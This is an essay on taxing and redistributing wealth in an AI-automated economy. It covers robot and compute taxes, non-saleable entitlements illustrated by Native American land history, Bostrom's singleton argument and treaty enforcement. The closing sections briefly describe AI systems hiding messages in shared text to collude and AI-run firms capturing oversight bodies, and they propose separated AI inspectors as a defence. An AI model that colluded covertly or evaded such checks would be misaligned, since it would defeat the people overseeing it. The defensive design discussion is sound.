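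Robot taxes depart from a classic result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under their assumptions, a government that needs revenue should tax what people consume, not the machines and materials that firms use to produce it, because taxing those makes the whole economy produce less. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a different conclusion because the robot tax can change the relative pay of the two groups of workers, which their other taxes can't do.

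That advantage disappears with complete automation. Once robots do all the routine work, routine workers have no wage to protect, and Guerreiro and colleagues find that a robot tax would reduce output without reducing inequality. The argument also depends on young people being able to enter other careers. If AI could do that work too, foreseeing automation wouldn't help students, and the tax would fall from 7% to zero just as they needed another form of support.

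### Taxing an economy that doesn't need people

As automation spreads, a government might care less about saving jobs than about raising revenue. Most rich countries get much of their revenue from taxes on work, and automation moves income from wages to capital, which they tax more lightly. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure (2026)* estimates the effect for the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises economic output by 12%, but automating public services further makes them harder to fund in the Union as a whole and in all but two member states, because the lost tax revenue outweighs the savings.

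The government collects less revenue if foreigners own the new machines, because the profits leave the country and escape taxes on consumption and, in many cases, on capital. The estimate doesn't include any job losses, which would reduce revenue further and increase spending on benefits.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines what a government should tax as AI displaces people. It divides the transition into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of the economy's output for their own purposes. (Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and say the company had no input into the paper.)

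For the first stage they recommend taxes on consumption. A steady 25% tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. It therefore still raises money when wages have gone, and it doesn't discourage saving. They also favour taxes on things whose supply is fixed, such as land, radio spectrum and orbital slots for satellites, because taxing them doesn't reduce the supply.

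Consumption taxes have a large weakness as a way to protect the human share of wealth, because AI-run holdings that reinvest everything consume nothing and so pay no tax. If people own 90 units of wealth and such holdings own 10, a consumption tax moves money among people, which could keep some of them out of poverty, but it takes nothing from the 10 units.

Korinek and Lockwood accept this, and for the second stage they would tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare the problem to harvesting. Suppose AI systems own capital of 100, which grows by 10% a year after their own spending. A 4% tax gives people 4.4 in the first year and leaves 105.6 to grow. A 10% tax gives them 11 but leaves only 99, so the payments shrink by 1% a year. After about 15 years the lower tax pays more each year than the higher one, and the difference keeps increasing.

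Under the simplest assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4% a year. This rate doesn't depend on what the AI systems want or how productive they are. Under another plausible assumption, and with capital that grows by 20% a year, the best rate rises to about 11%.

In the 90 and 10 example, a 4% tax on AI-run holdings would make the human share of wealth settle at 80% instead of falling towards zero, if people added the proceeds to their wealth and spent 5% of the total each year. The arithmetic is the same as for a levy that companies pay in shares. People would have to save most of the proceeds. In Korinek and Lockwood's own model, they own nothing and live entirely on the tax, so their share of wealth is zero from the start and their income depends on the government's ability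 to keep collecting it. The AI systems in the model never hide their assets or lobby for a lower rate.

### What robot, token and compute taxes would fall on

Public proposals for taxing automation tend to target whatever is easiest to see. The table sorts the main ones into Korinek and Lockwood's two stages and shows how each would affect a haulier deciding whether to replace a dispatcher with software.

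| Tax | What it falls on | Stage | Effect on the haulier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax on consumers | AI output that people buy for themselves | first | none, because businesses are exempt |
| Tax on robot services | for example, robotic cleaning of people's homes | first | none |
| Compute tax | the computers that run AI | mainly second | makes the software slightly dearer |
| Robot tax | physical machines | mainly second | none, because his new dispatcher isn't a robot |

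Korinek and Lockwood exempt businesses from token taxes for the reason that Diamond and Mirrlees gave. They study taxes meant to raise revenue and leave out those meant to change behaviour, so their exemption does not contradict Falk and Tsoukalas, who want to tax business use because they think it does harm. Korinek has also argued, with Joseph Stiglitz, that taxes on labour-replacing technology could steer inventors towards technology that helps workers. He and Lockwood note that such steering stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

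Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* says that the idea of taxing computing power has recently gained ground in public debate, and that some supporters would use the revenue for a basic income. The libertarian think tank allows that AI may one day justify changes to the tax system, but objects that current proposals rest on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

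A stronger objection is that computing is a poor measure of displacement. If the haulier's software read 2 million tokens a day at Meta's price of ten cents per million, the tokens would cost him 20 cents a day. To add 60 dollars a day, which is 30% of a dispatcher's daily wage of 200 dollars, the tax would have to be 300 times the price of the tokens. A biologist who used the same model to search for new antibiotics would pay the same tax rate, although she had replaced nobody.

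A tax on each automated task avoids this, but someone has to count the tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a tax authority, unlike a rival firm, can demand payroll and purchasing records. The tax rate doesn't have to be very accurate. In the example with seven firms, a tax of 0.15, half the correct amount, would reduce automation to 50% and recover three quarters of the profit that competition destroys.

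Counting automated jobs would get harder over time. A haulier that replaced ten dispatchers with AI has fairly clearly automated ten jobs. A new haulier that never employed dispatchers has dismissed nobody, so a tax on dismissals would give it an advantage over the older firm. The tax authority would have to estimate how many people the new firm would have hired without AI. For a company that sells something no person ever made, to customers that aren't people, no sensible estimate would be possible. Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that firms could move automated work to a country without the tax.

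## Entitlements that cannot be sold or competed away

A binding entitlement is a claim to income or resources that its holder cannot sell and others cannot lawfully remove. It should therefore be more durable than a public fund, an automation tax or a grant of company shares, since parliaments can cut the fund's payout or the tax rate, and people who receive shares can sell them.

To work in an economy where AI-run holdings outgrow people's, an entitlement must consist of real resources, such as electricity or land, or of a share of everything the economy produces. The holder must be unable to sell it or pledge it as security for a loan. Changing it must also require more than an ordinary majority, such as two thirds of the votes in two successive parliaments. Alaska's oil dividend lacks this last protection, so legislators can set a new amount every year.

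### Cash, quantities and fractions

Suppose electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, and a country of 5 million people produces 50 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its government could promise each citizen $1,000 a year, 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or one ten-millionth of the country's electricity. At that price, all three promises are worth the same. The table shows how many kilowatt-hours a citizen would get if AI-run firms then bid the price up fivefold.

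| Electricity output | $1,000 in cash | Fixed quantity | Fixed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, at the old price | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Doubles, price up fivefold | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Halves, price up fivefold | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The cash loses most of its value even when the country produces twice as much. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems use land or energy more efficiently than people do, markets will tend to move those resources away from people. The fixed quantity holds up better, but in the last row it would take the country's entire output, and a government would probably break that promise, whereas it can always pay a fraction of output.

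Governments usually protect cash payments by raising them in line with consumer prices, which works only if the price index matches what the recipient buys. Suppose rents and energy prices quadruple while everything else falls to a tenth of its old price. For an average household that used to spend a fifth of its money on rent and energy, the cost of living falls by 12%, so the government cuts a payment of $12,000 to $10,560. A poorer recipient who used to spend a third of her money on rent and energy now needs $16,800 to buy what $12,000 bought before.

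An entitlement to a fraction of total output also directly protects the human share of income. If people jointly hold a claim to 30% of output, their share can't fall below 30% however little they save, because spending this year's payment doesn't reduce next year's. But the claim works like a permanent 30% tax on output, so it would discourage investment.

### Why weaker traders survive when they can't sell everything

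Suppose Ben has an income of 1 a year for life and the interest rate is 5%. A buyer would pay up to about 20 for that income if it never ended. If Ben sells it for 20 and spends half of what he has left each year, he will have about 0.02 after ten years. If the law stops him from selling or pledging any of it, he can always spend 1 a year. If he can pledge only a quarter, he can always spend at least 0.75.

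Blume and Easley found that impatient or mistaken traders eventually lose everything in complete markets, but their result depends on traders being able to pledge all their future income. Cao, in *Collateral Shortages, Asset Price and Investment Volatility with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, studies a market where people can borrow only against assets they already own. A trader who makes a bad bet loses the asset he pledged, but the lender can't take his future income, which he can use to trade again. Traders with wrong beliefs therefore survive indefinitely, although many may stay poor.

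*Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium* (Beker and Chattopadhyay, 2009) models two people whose incomes move randomly among a fixed set of levels and who can trade only one short-term asset, so they can't insure against everything. For most such income patterns, someone whose income always stays above some positive minimum can't end up with nothing, however impatient or mistaken she is, whereas with complete markets she would.

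To end up with nothing, she would have to hand over her whole income to her creditor year after year. At 5% interest, an income of 1 covers the interest on a debt of 20. If her income stays the same for many years, a debt of 21 grows beyond what a lender would accept, while a debt of 19 can be paid off. Her debt would have to stay at exactly the right level through every run of good or bad luck, which almost never happens.

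Beker and Chattopadhyay also found exceptions. In one example, a person receives everything at the start while her trading partner receives some income every year. With a suitably designed asset, she ends up with nothing even if she judges the odds correctly and is slightly more patient than he is. That is a reason to prefer a yearly entitlement to a single grant. In other cases, someone with a positive income every year still ends up with nothing, or both people repeatedly come close to having nothing. Having few assets to trade therefore doesn't guarantee anyone's survival, but a rule against pledging the income does.

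Limiting what people can trade can reverse who gains wealth. *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, 2013) models one type of person who knows how the economy's income behaves and another who is still learning. The learner loses wealth when both can bet on every outcome, but gains wealth when they can trade only a safe bond, and the better-informed person then ends up borrowing as much as lenders allow.

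Opening more markets to weaker traders can therefore harm them. *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints* (Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2019) gives the example of a government replacing pensions that pay a set income with pensions that workers invest themselves. In the paper's model, a worker who has to guess or learn the odds will almost surely lose everything in the long run to traders who already know them. He survives if his beliefs are as accurate as theirs. A loyal AI adviser could make his beliefs more accurate, but it wouldn't make him more patient.

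Beker and Chattopadhyay, like Blume and Easley, assume that total income stays within fixed bounds. If an economy of 100 units grew by 10% a year, a fixed income of 1 unit would fall from 1% of output to about 0.01% after 48 years. Barring people from selling an entitlement keeps them from ending up with nothing, but the entitlement can maintain their share of output only if it is a claim to a fraction of output.

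### When Native American land became saleable

Many Native American nations once held their land under something close to a binding entitlement. According to ICT's *How US Allotment Policy Devastated Native Lands*, local groups could use land and trade their rights with other members, but not with outsiders. In the 1830s, under US pressure for land, nations such as the Creek and Cherokee passed explicit laws against unauthorised sales and executed some prominent leaders who broke them.

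Congress ended this arrangement on many reservations with the Dawes Act of 1887. The government allotted 160 acres to each head of household and 80 to each single adult, and sold much of the rest as "surplus". It held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't freely sell it. But in 1906, Congress let officials declare owners competent and give them full title early. Project 1492 notes that full title also made the land taxable.

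Native land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. Washington State's education office, OSPI (2023), gives about 136 million acres in 1887 and 73 million in 1920. These totals alone are not enough to conclude that people will sell whatever the law lets them sell.

But families didn't choose most of this loss, because the government itself disposed of the surplus land. NativeLand.info's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* puts that land at about 60 million acres, two thirds of the 90 million lost. It was often the best land on the reservation, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*.

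The other 30 million acres or so include plots that families sold willingly, lost to swindlers or lost because they couldn't pay the taxes. The totals don't separate these causes, so we can't use them to estimate how much land families would have sold in a fair market. The history is much better evidence that a government can break its promises, and that a bar on sale is weak if officials can lift it for one family at a time.

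Land could also leave a family's control without a sale. In 1920, white tenants were leasing nearly a quarter of the remaining Native land, by OSPI's count, and according to NativeLand.info the owners didn't get full compensation for such leases. A binding entitlement would therefore need limits on long leases too, or an AI-run holding could rent land it couldn't buy.

### What the bar on sale cost

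Congress stopped allotment in 1934 and indefinitely extended the trust on every plot still held that way. On many reservations, land that a family can't freely sell now lies next to land under full ownership. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite data from 1974 to 2012 to compare neighbouring plots. They found that full ownership increased land use by about half a standard deviation. By their rough estimate, it adds $973 to $4,765 per acre to the land's value, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a 160-acre plot.

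The officials who granted full title might have favoured better land or better farmers. To account for this, Dippel and colleagues compared plots within areas of two miles by two miles. They also used the fact that young children received their plots later, which made them less likely to get full title before 1934 for reasons unrelated to land quality.

There is evidence that the bar on selling land reduced its use in two ways. Banks won't readily lend against land they can't seize and sell, so owners struggle to pay for buildings or equipment. Each plot also passes to more and more heirs. If every owner leaves land to four children, a 160-acre plot has 64 owners after three generations, and many of them may have to agree before anyone can build on it.

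These figures don't show that the families would have been better off with full title. The satellites recorded land use, not ownership, so some of the gain may have gone to outsiders who bought the land. Land that tribes own jointly also did better than individual trust plots. Development on tribal land pulled ahead of development on trust plots about as fast as development on fully owned land did, although overall use of tribal land remained closer to that of the trust plots.

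Dippel and colleagues conclude that either full ownership or a return to tribal ownership would be better than keeping plots in individual trust, and that each tribe should choose. An entitlement in an AI economy could easily avoid the problem of heirs by beginning at a person's birth and ending at her death. The problem of credit is harder to avoid, because a lender can't rely on a claim that the borrower can't pledge.

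### A bar that shareholders can lift

Under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971, Alaska Natives gave up their land claims in return for about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. Most of the land and money went to new corporations, whose shares Alaska Natives owned but couldn't sell for 20 years.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-241* (1988) amended the 1971 act before shares could be sold in 1991, keeping the ban on sales in place indefinitely unless a corporation's own shareholders vote to end it. A critic of the bill, in a document held at the Reagan Library, objected that the 1971 act had assured shareholders they could get fair value for their shares after 20 years. The critic also called the voting procedures "extremely complex, burdensome".

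The rules favour keeping the bar on selling shares. Holders of a quarter of a corporation's voting power can petition for a vote on lifting it, according to Justia's *Title 43—Public Lands*. But lifting the bar takes a majority of the total voting power, which includes shares whose owners don't vote, according to the text from GovInfo. If the owners of 600 out of 1,000 shares vote and 450 want to lift the bar, it stays, even though three quarters of the votes cast were for lifting it.

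The law also keeps control from passing to outsiders through inheritance. Under *P.L. 92–203* (1971), as published by the Social Security Administration, inherited shares carry no vote if the heir is neither a Native nor a descendant of a Native. The vote returns if the shares later pass lawfully to a Native or a descendant.

Keeping their shares would do little for shareholders if their corporation could lose its land, so the amendments also protected undeveloped land and let corporations put assets into trusts for shareholders. *ANCSA at 35* (2007) compares the result to the 1934 act, but without a federal trustee. It also warns against comparing the Alaska settlement too closely to allotment, because allotment aimed to end a reservation system that had never widely existed in Alaska.

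Even so, who could lift the ban on sales seems important. A settler who wanted a plot in 1910 needed one family to sell and one official to approve the sale, whereas an outsider who wants to buy into an Alaska Native corporation must wait for a majority of all shareholders to lift the ban. But Congress extended the Alaskan ban by ordinary legislation and can repeal it the same way, so the shares are still not a binding entitlement.

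### Compute, energy and income guarantees

In a 2024 podcast interview, Sam Altman wondered whether everyone might receive a share of a future AI model's computing power instead of a basic income. People could use their share, donate it or resell it. Computing power would probably be valuable in an economy run by AI, but most people would have to sell some of theirs to buy food and other necessities. The rule should let them sell this year's computing hours but not future years'. The guarantee would also have to cover a fraction of all computing capacity, because a fixed number of hours on today's chips may be nearly worthless in twenty years.

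Electricity has the advantage that people need it themselves. Suppose someone is entitled to 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, uses 4,000 and sells the rest. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, she earns $1,200. If data centres bid the price up to $2, she earns $12,000 and can still heat her home. South Africa already gives many poor households free electricity, but only 50 kilowatt-hours a month, and the government can change the amount as it can any other policy.

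A constitution could guarantee an income. About 77% of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional basic income in a 2016 referendum. The proposed text left the amount to ordinary law, so a later parliament could have cut the payment to very little without amending the constitution. To prevent this, the text would have to include a formula, such as a tenth of national output divided equally among residents.

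People will also need AI agents to bid and bargain for them, and Kulveit thinks companies will have better ones. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, suggests giving each person's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority for their tasks. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" is met when no one would prefer another person's purchases to their own.

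Suppose Ann and Ben each get 100 credits to bid on 60 computing hours and 20 priority slots. Ann bids all her credits on computing. Ben bids 20 on computing and 80 on slots. Computing then costs 2 credits an hour and slots cost 4 each, so Ann gets 50 hours, while Ben gets 10 hours and all 20 slots. Each could have bought the other's bundle for the same 100 credits, so neither has reason to envy the other.

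The auction gives people equal purchasing power, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly. They cite early evidence that better AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other protection.

Equal credits aren't automatically a binding entitlement either. If people can exchange them for dollars, rich users can buy more and the equality disappears. Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to control such exchanges, but they think a currency completely sealed off from the ordinary economy would be useless. If people's agents hold 1,000 credits in total and companies' agents hold the same, people can buy half of what is for sale. If the companies' credits grow to 9,000, people can buy only a tenth. To keep their share, people would need a fixed fraction of each new issue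 of credits. Tomašev and colleagues envisage renewing the credits regularly, but they don't propose a fixed fraction.

### Whether adults should be free to sell

A ban on selling an entitlement will sometimes hurt the person it is meant to protect. A seriously ill 60-year-old dispatcher might sensibly prefer to receive ten years of payments now, and a young couple might want to borrow against their claims to start a business. Dippel and colleagues point out that it is rarely clear when a voluntary sale is a mistake.

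Blume and colleagues offer a defence of restrictions that doesn't assume people are foolish. Two people who trade because they disagree about the future both expect to gain, but they can't both be right. In one of their examples, one person thinks an event has a 60% chance and the other thinks 40%, so they bet on it. If the true chance is between about 45% and 55%, both would do better on average by dividing everything equally than by betting. Outside that range, a ban on betting would hurt whichever of them judged better. The defence applies to someone who sells her claim because she expects chip shares to soar, but not to the sick dispatcher.

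A stronger reason to bar sales is that they harm people other than the seller. If she sells her claim to an AI-run holding, the human share of income falls a little, and so does whatever political influence comes with it. One sale makes no noticeable difference, just as no single haulier causes displacement by replacing his dispatchers, but millions of sales would. If she later runs out of money, her family or taxpayers may also have to support her.

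This suggests a milder rule that would let people sell their claims to one another but not to AI-run holdings, much as members of the Cherokee and Creek nations could trade land rights among themselves. People would then keep their combined share, although some could still end up with nothing. An AI-run holding might also pay a person to buy claims on its behalf, so someone would have to check who controlled each buyer.

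Alternatively, people could pledge a limited part of their income, such as the quarter in Ben's example, or borrow against only the next year or two of payments. Either rule would restore some credit while protecting a minimum income for everyone. Cao's simulations are also evidence against stricter limits, because closing financial markets altogether did not make asset prices steadier and sometimes left everyone worse off.

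People who can't sell their claims depend heavily on whoever enforces those claims. A homeowner who stops trusting her government can sell her house and leave, but someone with a claim that can't be sold can only hope that the government keeps its word. Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa and Comanche could lose reservation land only if three quarters of their adult men signed an agreement. Congress opened the land to settlers without enough valid signatures, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had the power to do so.

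## Whether the remedies need a central power

The Kiowa and Comanche had a treaty, but no higher authority could make Congress honour it. Public funds, automation taxes and entitlements have the same weakness, because someone has to collect the levy, count the automated tasks and refuse to register forbidden sales, and keep doing so for decades while AI-run holdings grow richer. Competition can also weaken the enforcer, since a government that taxes automation may lose companies to its neighbours, then revenue, and eventually the ability to enforce its own laws.

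Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, concluded that if competition works against the things we value, only a singleton can protect them.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom imagines that people learn to copy their minds onto computers. A copy can then buy arithmetic from one supplier and language from another, and eventually pay a specialist program to make its personal decisions. Some copies would rather do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The result could be a rich and complex society with no conscious being in it. In a second scenario the workers stay conscious, but only endless dull work pays. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that we have no good reason to assume evolution will avoid them.

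He wants to preserve consciousness and pleasures such as humour, love and games, and he would welcome silicon minds that had them. His argument still applies to humans' share of resources, because its premise is that those who spend resources on living well grow more slowly than those who don't.

One response would be to stop ruthless competitors from ever appearing. Bostrom thinks this would fail. Careful copying could prevent random errors, but nobody could foresee how minds would change as they learned and combined, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure for an advantage. The alternative is to change which competitors succeed. Bostrom names several ways to do that:

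- a ban on outsourcing mental work, which he considers crude and costly
- a tax on outsourcing, with subsidies for beings that keep their full minds
- limits on what the other kind may own
- guaranteed enforcement of property rights
- a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds of agent

These are similar to the automation tax, the levy and the binding entitlement. Bostrom wouldn't use them in every case. He accepts that robots that felt nothing could be a benefit on balance. If they raised total wealth from 100 to 1,000 and kept 800, people would have 200 instead of 100.

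He doubts that free markets would achieve this unaided. Powerful competitors might steal, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Owners' values might drift over the generations. And the survival of beings like us is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they pay for it. A million people might each want it but spend their money on something else, because they see that their own contribution would make no difference.

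The argument that these policies need a singleton rests on competition between countries. A country that favours its people at the expense of output can control competition inside its borders, but Bostrom argues that selection then starts again between countries. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units. One grows by 10% a year, and the other accepts 8% to keep its people in charge. After 44 years the slower-growing country produces 31% of their combined output. Its leaders could foresee this and might abandon the policy long before then. A singleton has no external competitors, so it can accept lower productivity.

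The weak point in Bostrom's argument is its comparison between countries and firms. A haulier who loses his customers goes bankrupt, but the careful country still has its land, courts and army, and is about 30 times as rich as it was. It suffers an absolute loss only if its rival uses the extra wealth to conquer it, buy it up or outbid it for energy. Also, a policy that made the country a tenth poorer once, without slowing its growth, would leave it with 47% of the combined output indefinitely. The argument is therefore strong against remedies that reduce growth every year, but weak against those that don't, such as a tax on land.

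### What would count as a singleton

*What Is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" in a much broader sense than "world government". A singleton has a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

A world republic would qualify as a singleton, and so would a stable alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that intervened so rarely that hardly anyone noticed it. Even a moral code could be a singleton, if it told its followers to favour one another and enough people followed it that everyone else gained by joining. A singleton could contain as many independent people and firms as a liberal democracy does.

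This definition is so broad that a treaty among the great powers could count as a singleton if no outsider could defy it and no member could leave. So people who reject a world government haven't necessarily rejected what Bostrom recommends. They may disagree with him mainly about how much power the enforcer needs and whether anyone should be able to remove it.

### All the eggs in one basket

A body strong enough to tax every AI-run holding in the world would be the kind of power that rivalry is meant to prevent. Bostrom raises this objection himself. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to a country that does better. None of this would help under a bad singleton. Better surveillance could also let it detect every challenge early, and he warns that an oppressive regime could become global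 and permanent.

AI makes the objection stronger, because a central enforcer would probably rely on AI systems. Plotters in a multipolar world have to win over many systems. If a single office collected the levy, kept the register of owners and commanded the means of enforcement, plotters could concentrate on that office, and most of the coordination they needed would already be done.

Creating a singleton is also risky. Bostrom noted that a nation trying to impose one by force could do great harm while others were still able to resist. He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, since human organisation has grown from bands to cities to nations and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence, because we have seen only one history and empires have broken up many times. He treated the question of what to promote now as separate from his argument,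 so he didn't recommend that anyone set out to build one.

### What one country can enforce

A single country has most power over things that can't leave. It can tax land, reserve part of its electricity for residents and refuse to recognise the sale of an entitlement in its courts. A levy on companies is harder to collect. Suppose a firm is worth 1,000 and earns 100 a year, 5 of it from one country. If that country demanded new shares worth 2.5% of the whole firm each year, the levy would cost 25, and the firm would lose less by leaving. A bloc of countries that supplied 40 of the 100 could collect the same levy, because leaving would cost the firm 40 a year. The bloc needs to supply at least a quarter of the firm's profits (the 2.5% levy divided by the 10% return).

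A small country can avoid the problem by scaling its levy to local profits. The levy would then be 1.25 a year, and the firm would stay. But the country's claim on AI wealth would be only as large as its share of the firm's customers, and that share would shrink if firms increasingly sold to one another. Governments would then have to rely on their control of territory, since even a firm with no human customers needs somewhere to put its machines.

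Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty with their own proposals, which include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on the assets AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on the revenue AI generates. The more value such rules sacrifice, the more firms gain by evading them. If only some countries adopted them, the strongest economies could be those where people mattered least. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard these measures mostly as stopgaps that depend on international coordination.

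### Whether governments would want to

A government that can protect its citizens also needs a reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues think that in the past, much of that reason was that citizens were useful as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

Human soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. A government that mistreats the population its army comes from risks a coup, and individual soldiers or police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. Rulers would also find automated officials attractive because, if the controls work, they don't take bribes, build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Competition between countries also encourages automation, since a state that insists on human officers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't.

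Redistribution could make people richer but more dependent on the state. A state funded by taxes on wages depends on its citizens for money, but if it instead collects the profits of AI firms and sends everyone a payment, the citizens depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people now need a well-behaved state to make up for an economy that no longer needs them. Any remedy that pays people through a government has this problem.

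The nearest thing to a test comes from what political scientists call rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have little need to tax their people.

| Country and resource | Before the money | What citizens received | Their political say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, oil | an established democracy | a welfare state and a large savings fund | unchanged |
| Botswana, diamonds | a newly independent democracy | schools, clinics and roads, with high inequality | regular elections, and a change of ruling party in 2024 |
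| Venezuela, oil | mostly dictatorship, then democracy from 1958 | cheap fuel and social programmes, then economic collapse | largely lost after 1999 |
| Kuwait, oil | a ruling family | free health care, public jobs and no income tax | an elected parliament, which the emir suspended in 2024 |
| Equatorial Guinea, oil | a dictatorship | little, and most people stayed poor | the same president since 1979 |

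Equatorial Guinea fits the theory of Kulveit and colleagues best. The distribution of income in Kuwait is harder to explain. Its rulers share oil money with citizens whose taxes they don't need, while foreigners make up most of the workforce and get far less, so usefulness alone doesn't decide who benefits. But citizens couldn't stop the emir from suspending parliament, and the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, the legal basis for the benefits. Kuwaitis have had a generous income for decades without a binding entitlement to it.

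Botswana's democracy was only a few years old when its first big diamond mine opened, so good results don't require a century of democratic practice. Venezuela lost its democracy after four decades of elections. Unlike the others, Norway still depends on its citizens' work to fund its government, which bears directly on the theory. It saves most of its oil money, so the fund pays for only about a fifth to a quarter of government spending, and taxpayers supply most of the rest.

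That safeguard would be difficult to copy once wages had gone. A government could pay each citizen 30,000 a year and tax back 10,000, but it would only be recovering its own money. Citizens would keep some leverage over the government if they owned shares or land in their own names, because it would then have to seize their property instead of just withholding payments.

Five countries chosen for their differences can't show how often things go wrong, and scholars still disagree about whether oil weakens democracy or weak states come to rely on oil. The comparison also understates the danger, because all five governments have needed human police and soldiers, and none has had to decide how to treat its citizens once it no longer needed people for those jobs. But it may overstate how easily a state could live off AI revenue, since oil lies under the state's own territory, while AI companies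 can move to a country that taxes them less. A state that can't collect much from them will need its people for longer.

### Treaties that make cheating unprofitable

Countries that can't enforce a levy alone could agree to enforce it together. But countries that stay outside the agreement may then attract all the companies, much as hauliers outside a pact gain when those inside it hold back.

Past treaties have reduced this problem by making it less attractive to stay out. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members may not trade those chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Poorer members also receive money to help them switch to alternatives. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

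The 2021 agreement on a minimum tax for large companies works differently. If a company's home country taxes its profits at less than 15%, other countries may collect the difference, so a government that undercuts the rest would hand them revenue. A levy on AI-run holdings could follow the same rule, so a firm that moved to a tax haven would owe as much as before. But the United States never adopted the scheme, and in 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from the rules that let other countries collect. This is discouraging, because most of the companies a levy on AI would have to reach are American.

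Governments could also control something AI firms need, most obviously advanced chips. American controls on chip sales to China show the strength and limits of this approach. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers could get licences only for Nvidia's second-tier chip, but were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. He thought they were many years behind. Control over chips would therefore give a treaty some years of leverage, which might be enough to establish public funds and entitlements but probably not to protect them indefinitely.

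### Several institutions and a few rules

Several human institutions, rather than one authority, could jointly enforce a few rules on AI-run firms and check one another. These might be courts, tax offices and audit bodies in different countries. The rules might cover who owns a firm, what levy it pays and whether it may buy people's entitlements.

How well this works depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose there are seven, and AI-run firms would have an independent one-in-five chance of capturing each.

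| Who must agree to act | Chance that captured bodies can act alone | Chance that they can block action |
|---|---|---|
| a single authority | 20% | 20% |
| four of seven | 3% | 3% |
| five of seven | 0.5% | 15% |
| all seven | 0.001% | 79% |

Requiring everyone's consent makes tyranny almost impossible but paralysis very likely. The framers of the American Constitution accepted a similar tradeoff, but it is a bad one for dealing with uncoordinated displacement, because the displacement continues when nobody acts.

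The important rules should probably be permanent by default. If the levy continues every year unless five of the seven bodies vote to end it, there is only a 0.5% chance that captured bodies could abolish it, and deadlock protects people instead of harming them. Alaska's yearly vote on its dividend has the opposite effect. Firms will still find loopholes, so closing one should take fewer votes than repealing the levy.

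These figures hold only if the seven bodies are independent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that we shouldn't count on the economy, the state and culture to restrain one another, because influence in one can be used to corrupt the others. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway both politicians and public attitudes. A rich AI-run sector would have reason to try to influence all seven bodies at once. If the bodies also took advice from copies of one AI model, a single flaw might compromise them together, and the chance of capture would return to roughly one in five. To stay independent, they would need different funders, different staff and AI systems from different developers.

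If these institutions could overcome any challenger, Bostrom would call them a singleton, though Drexler's supporters might call them checks and balances. They avoid the worst dangers of concentrated power only if no member can dismiss the others.

### Cooperation among people and among AI systems

The remedies require people to cooperate, and a strategy can aim for this while also keeping AI systems from conspiring, as safety through rivalry requires. Suppose two countries sign a treaty on a levy, and each uses its own AI inspector to examine companies in the other. Officials from the two countries meet, compare findings and agree on penalties. The inspectors have no contact, and each earns credit for evasion that the other side missed. If a company bribed one inspector, the other could still find the evasion in the same accounts.

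The separation wouldn't be perfect. Officials would want AI help with drafting and negotiation, so systems on both sides would read each other's text. They could hide messages in it, as one system did in the experiment with insider news and a remark about the weather. People could limit this by negotiating the main terms in person and by using AI systems that forget each draft. AI systems could still do ordinary business with each other, such as paying invoices, as long as people could inspect the records.

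The rivalry that keeps the inspectors honest also makes the treaty harder to sign. Tyler Cowen, who expects little collusion between American and Chinese AI systems, writes on Marginal Revolution that rich people don't collude much either, especially across borders. This suggests that a takeover is less likely, but also that the remedies will be harder to agree on, because an agreement to protect human shares is itself a kind of collusion, in people's favour. Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control, which is a fair question, since nobody chose the industrial revolution. But governments have banned some chemicals and taxed incomes, and the remedies need little more control than that.

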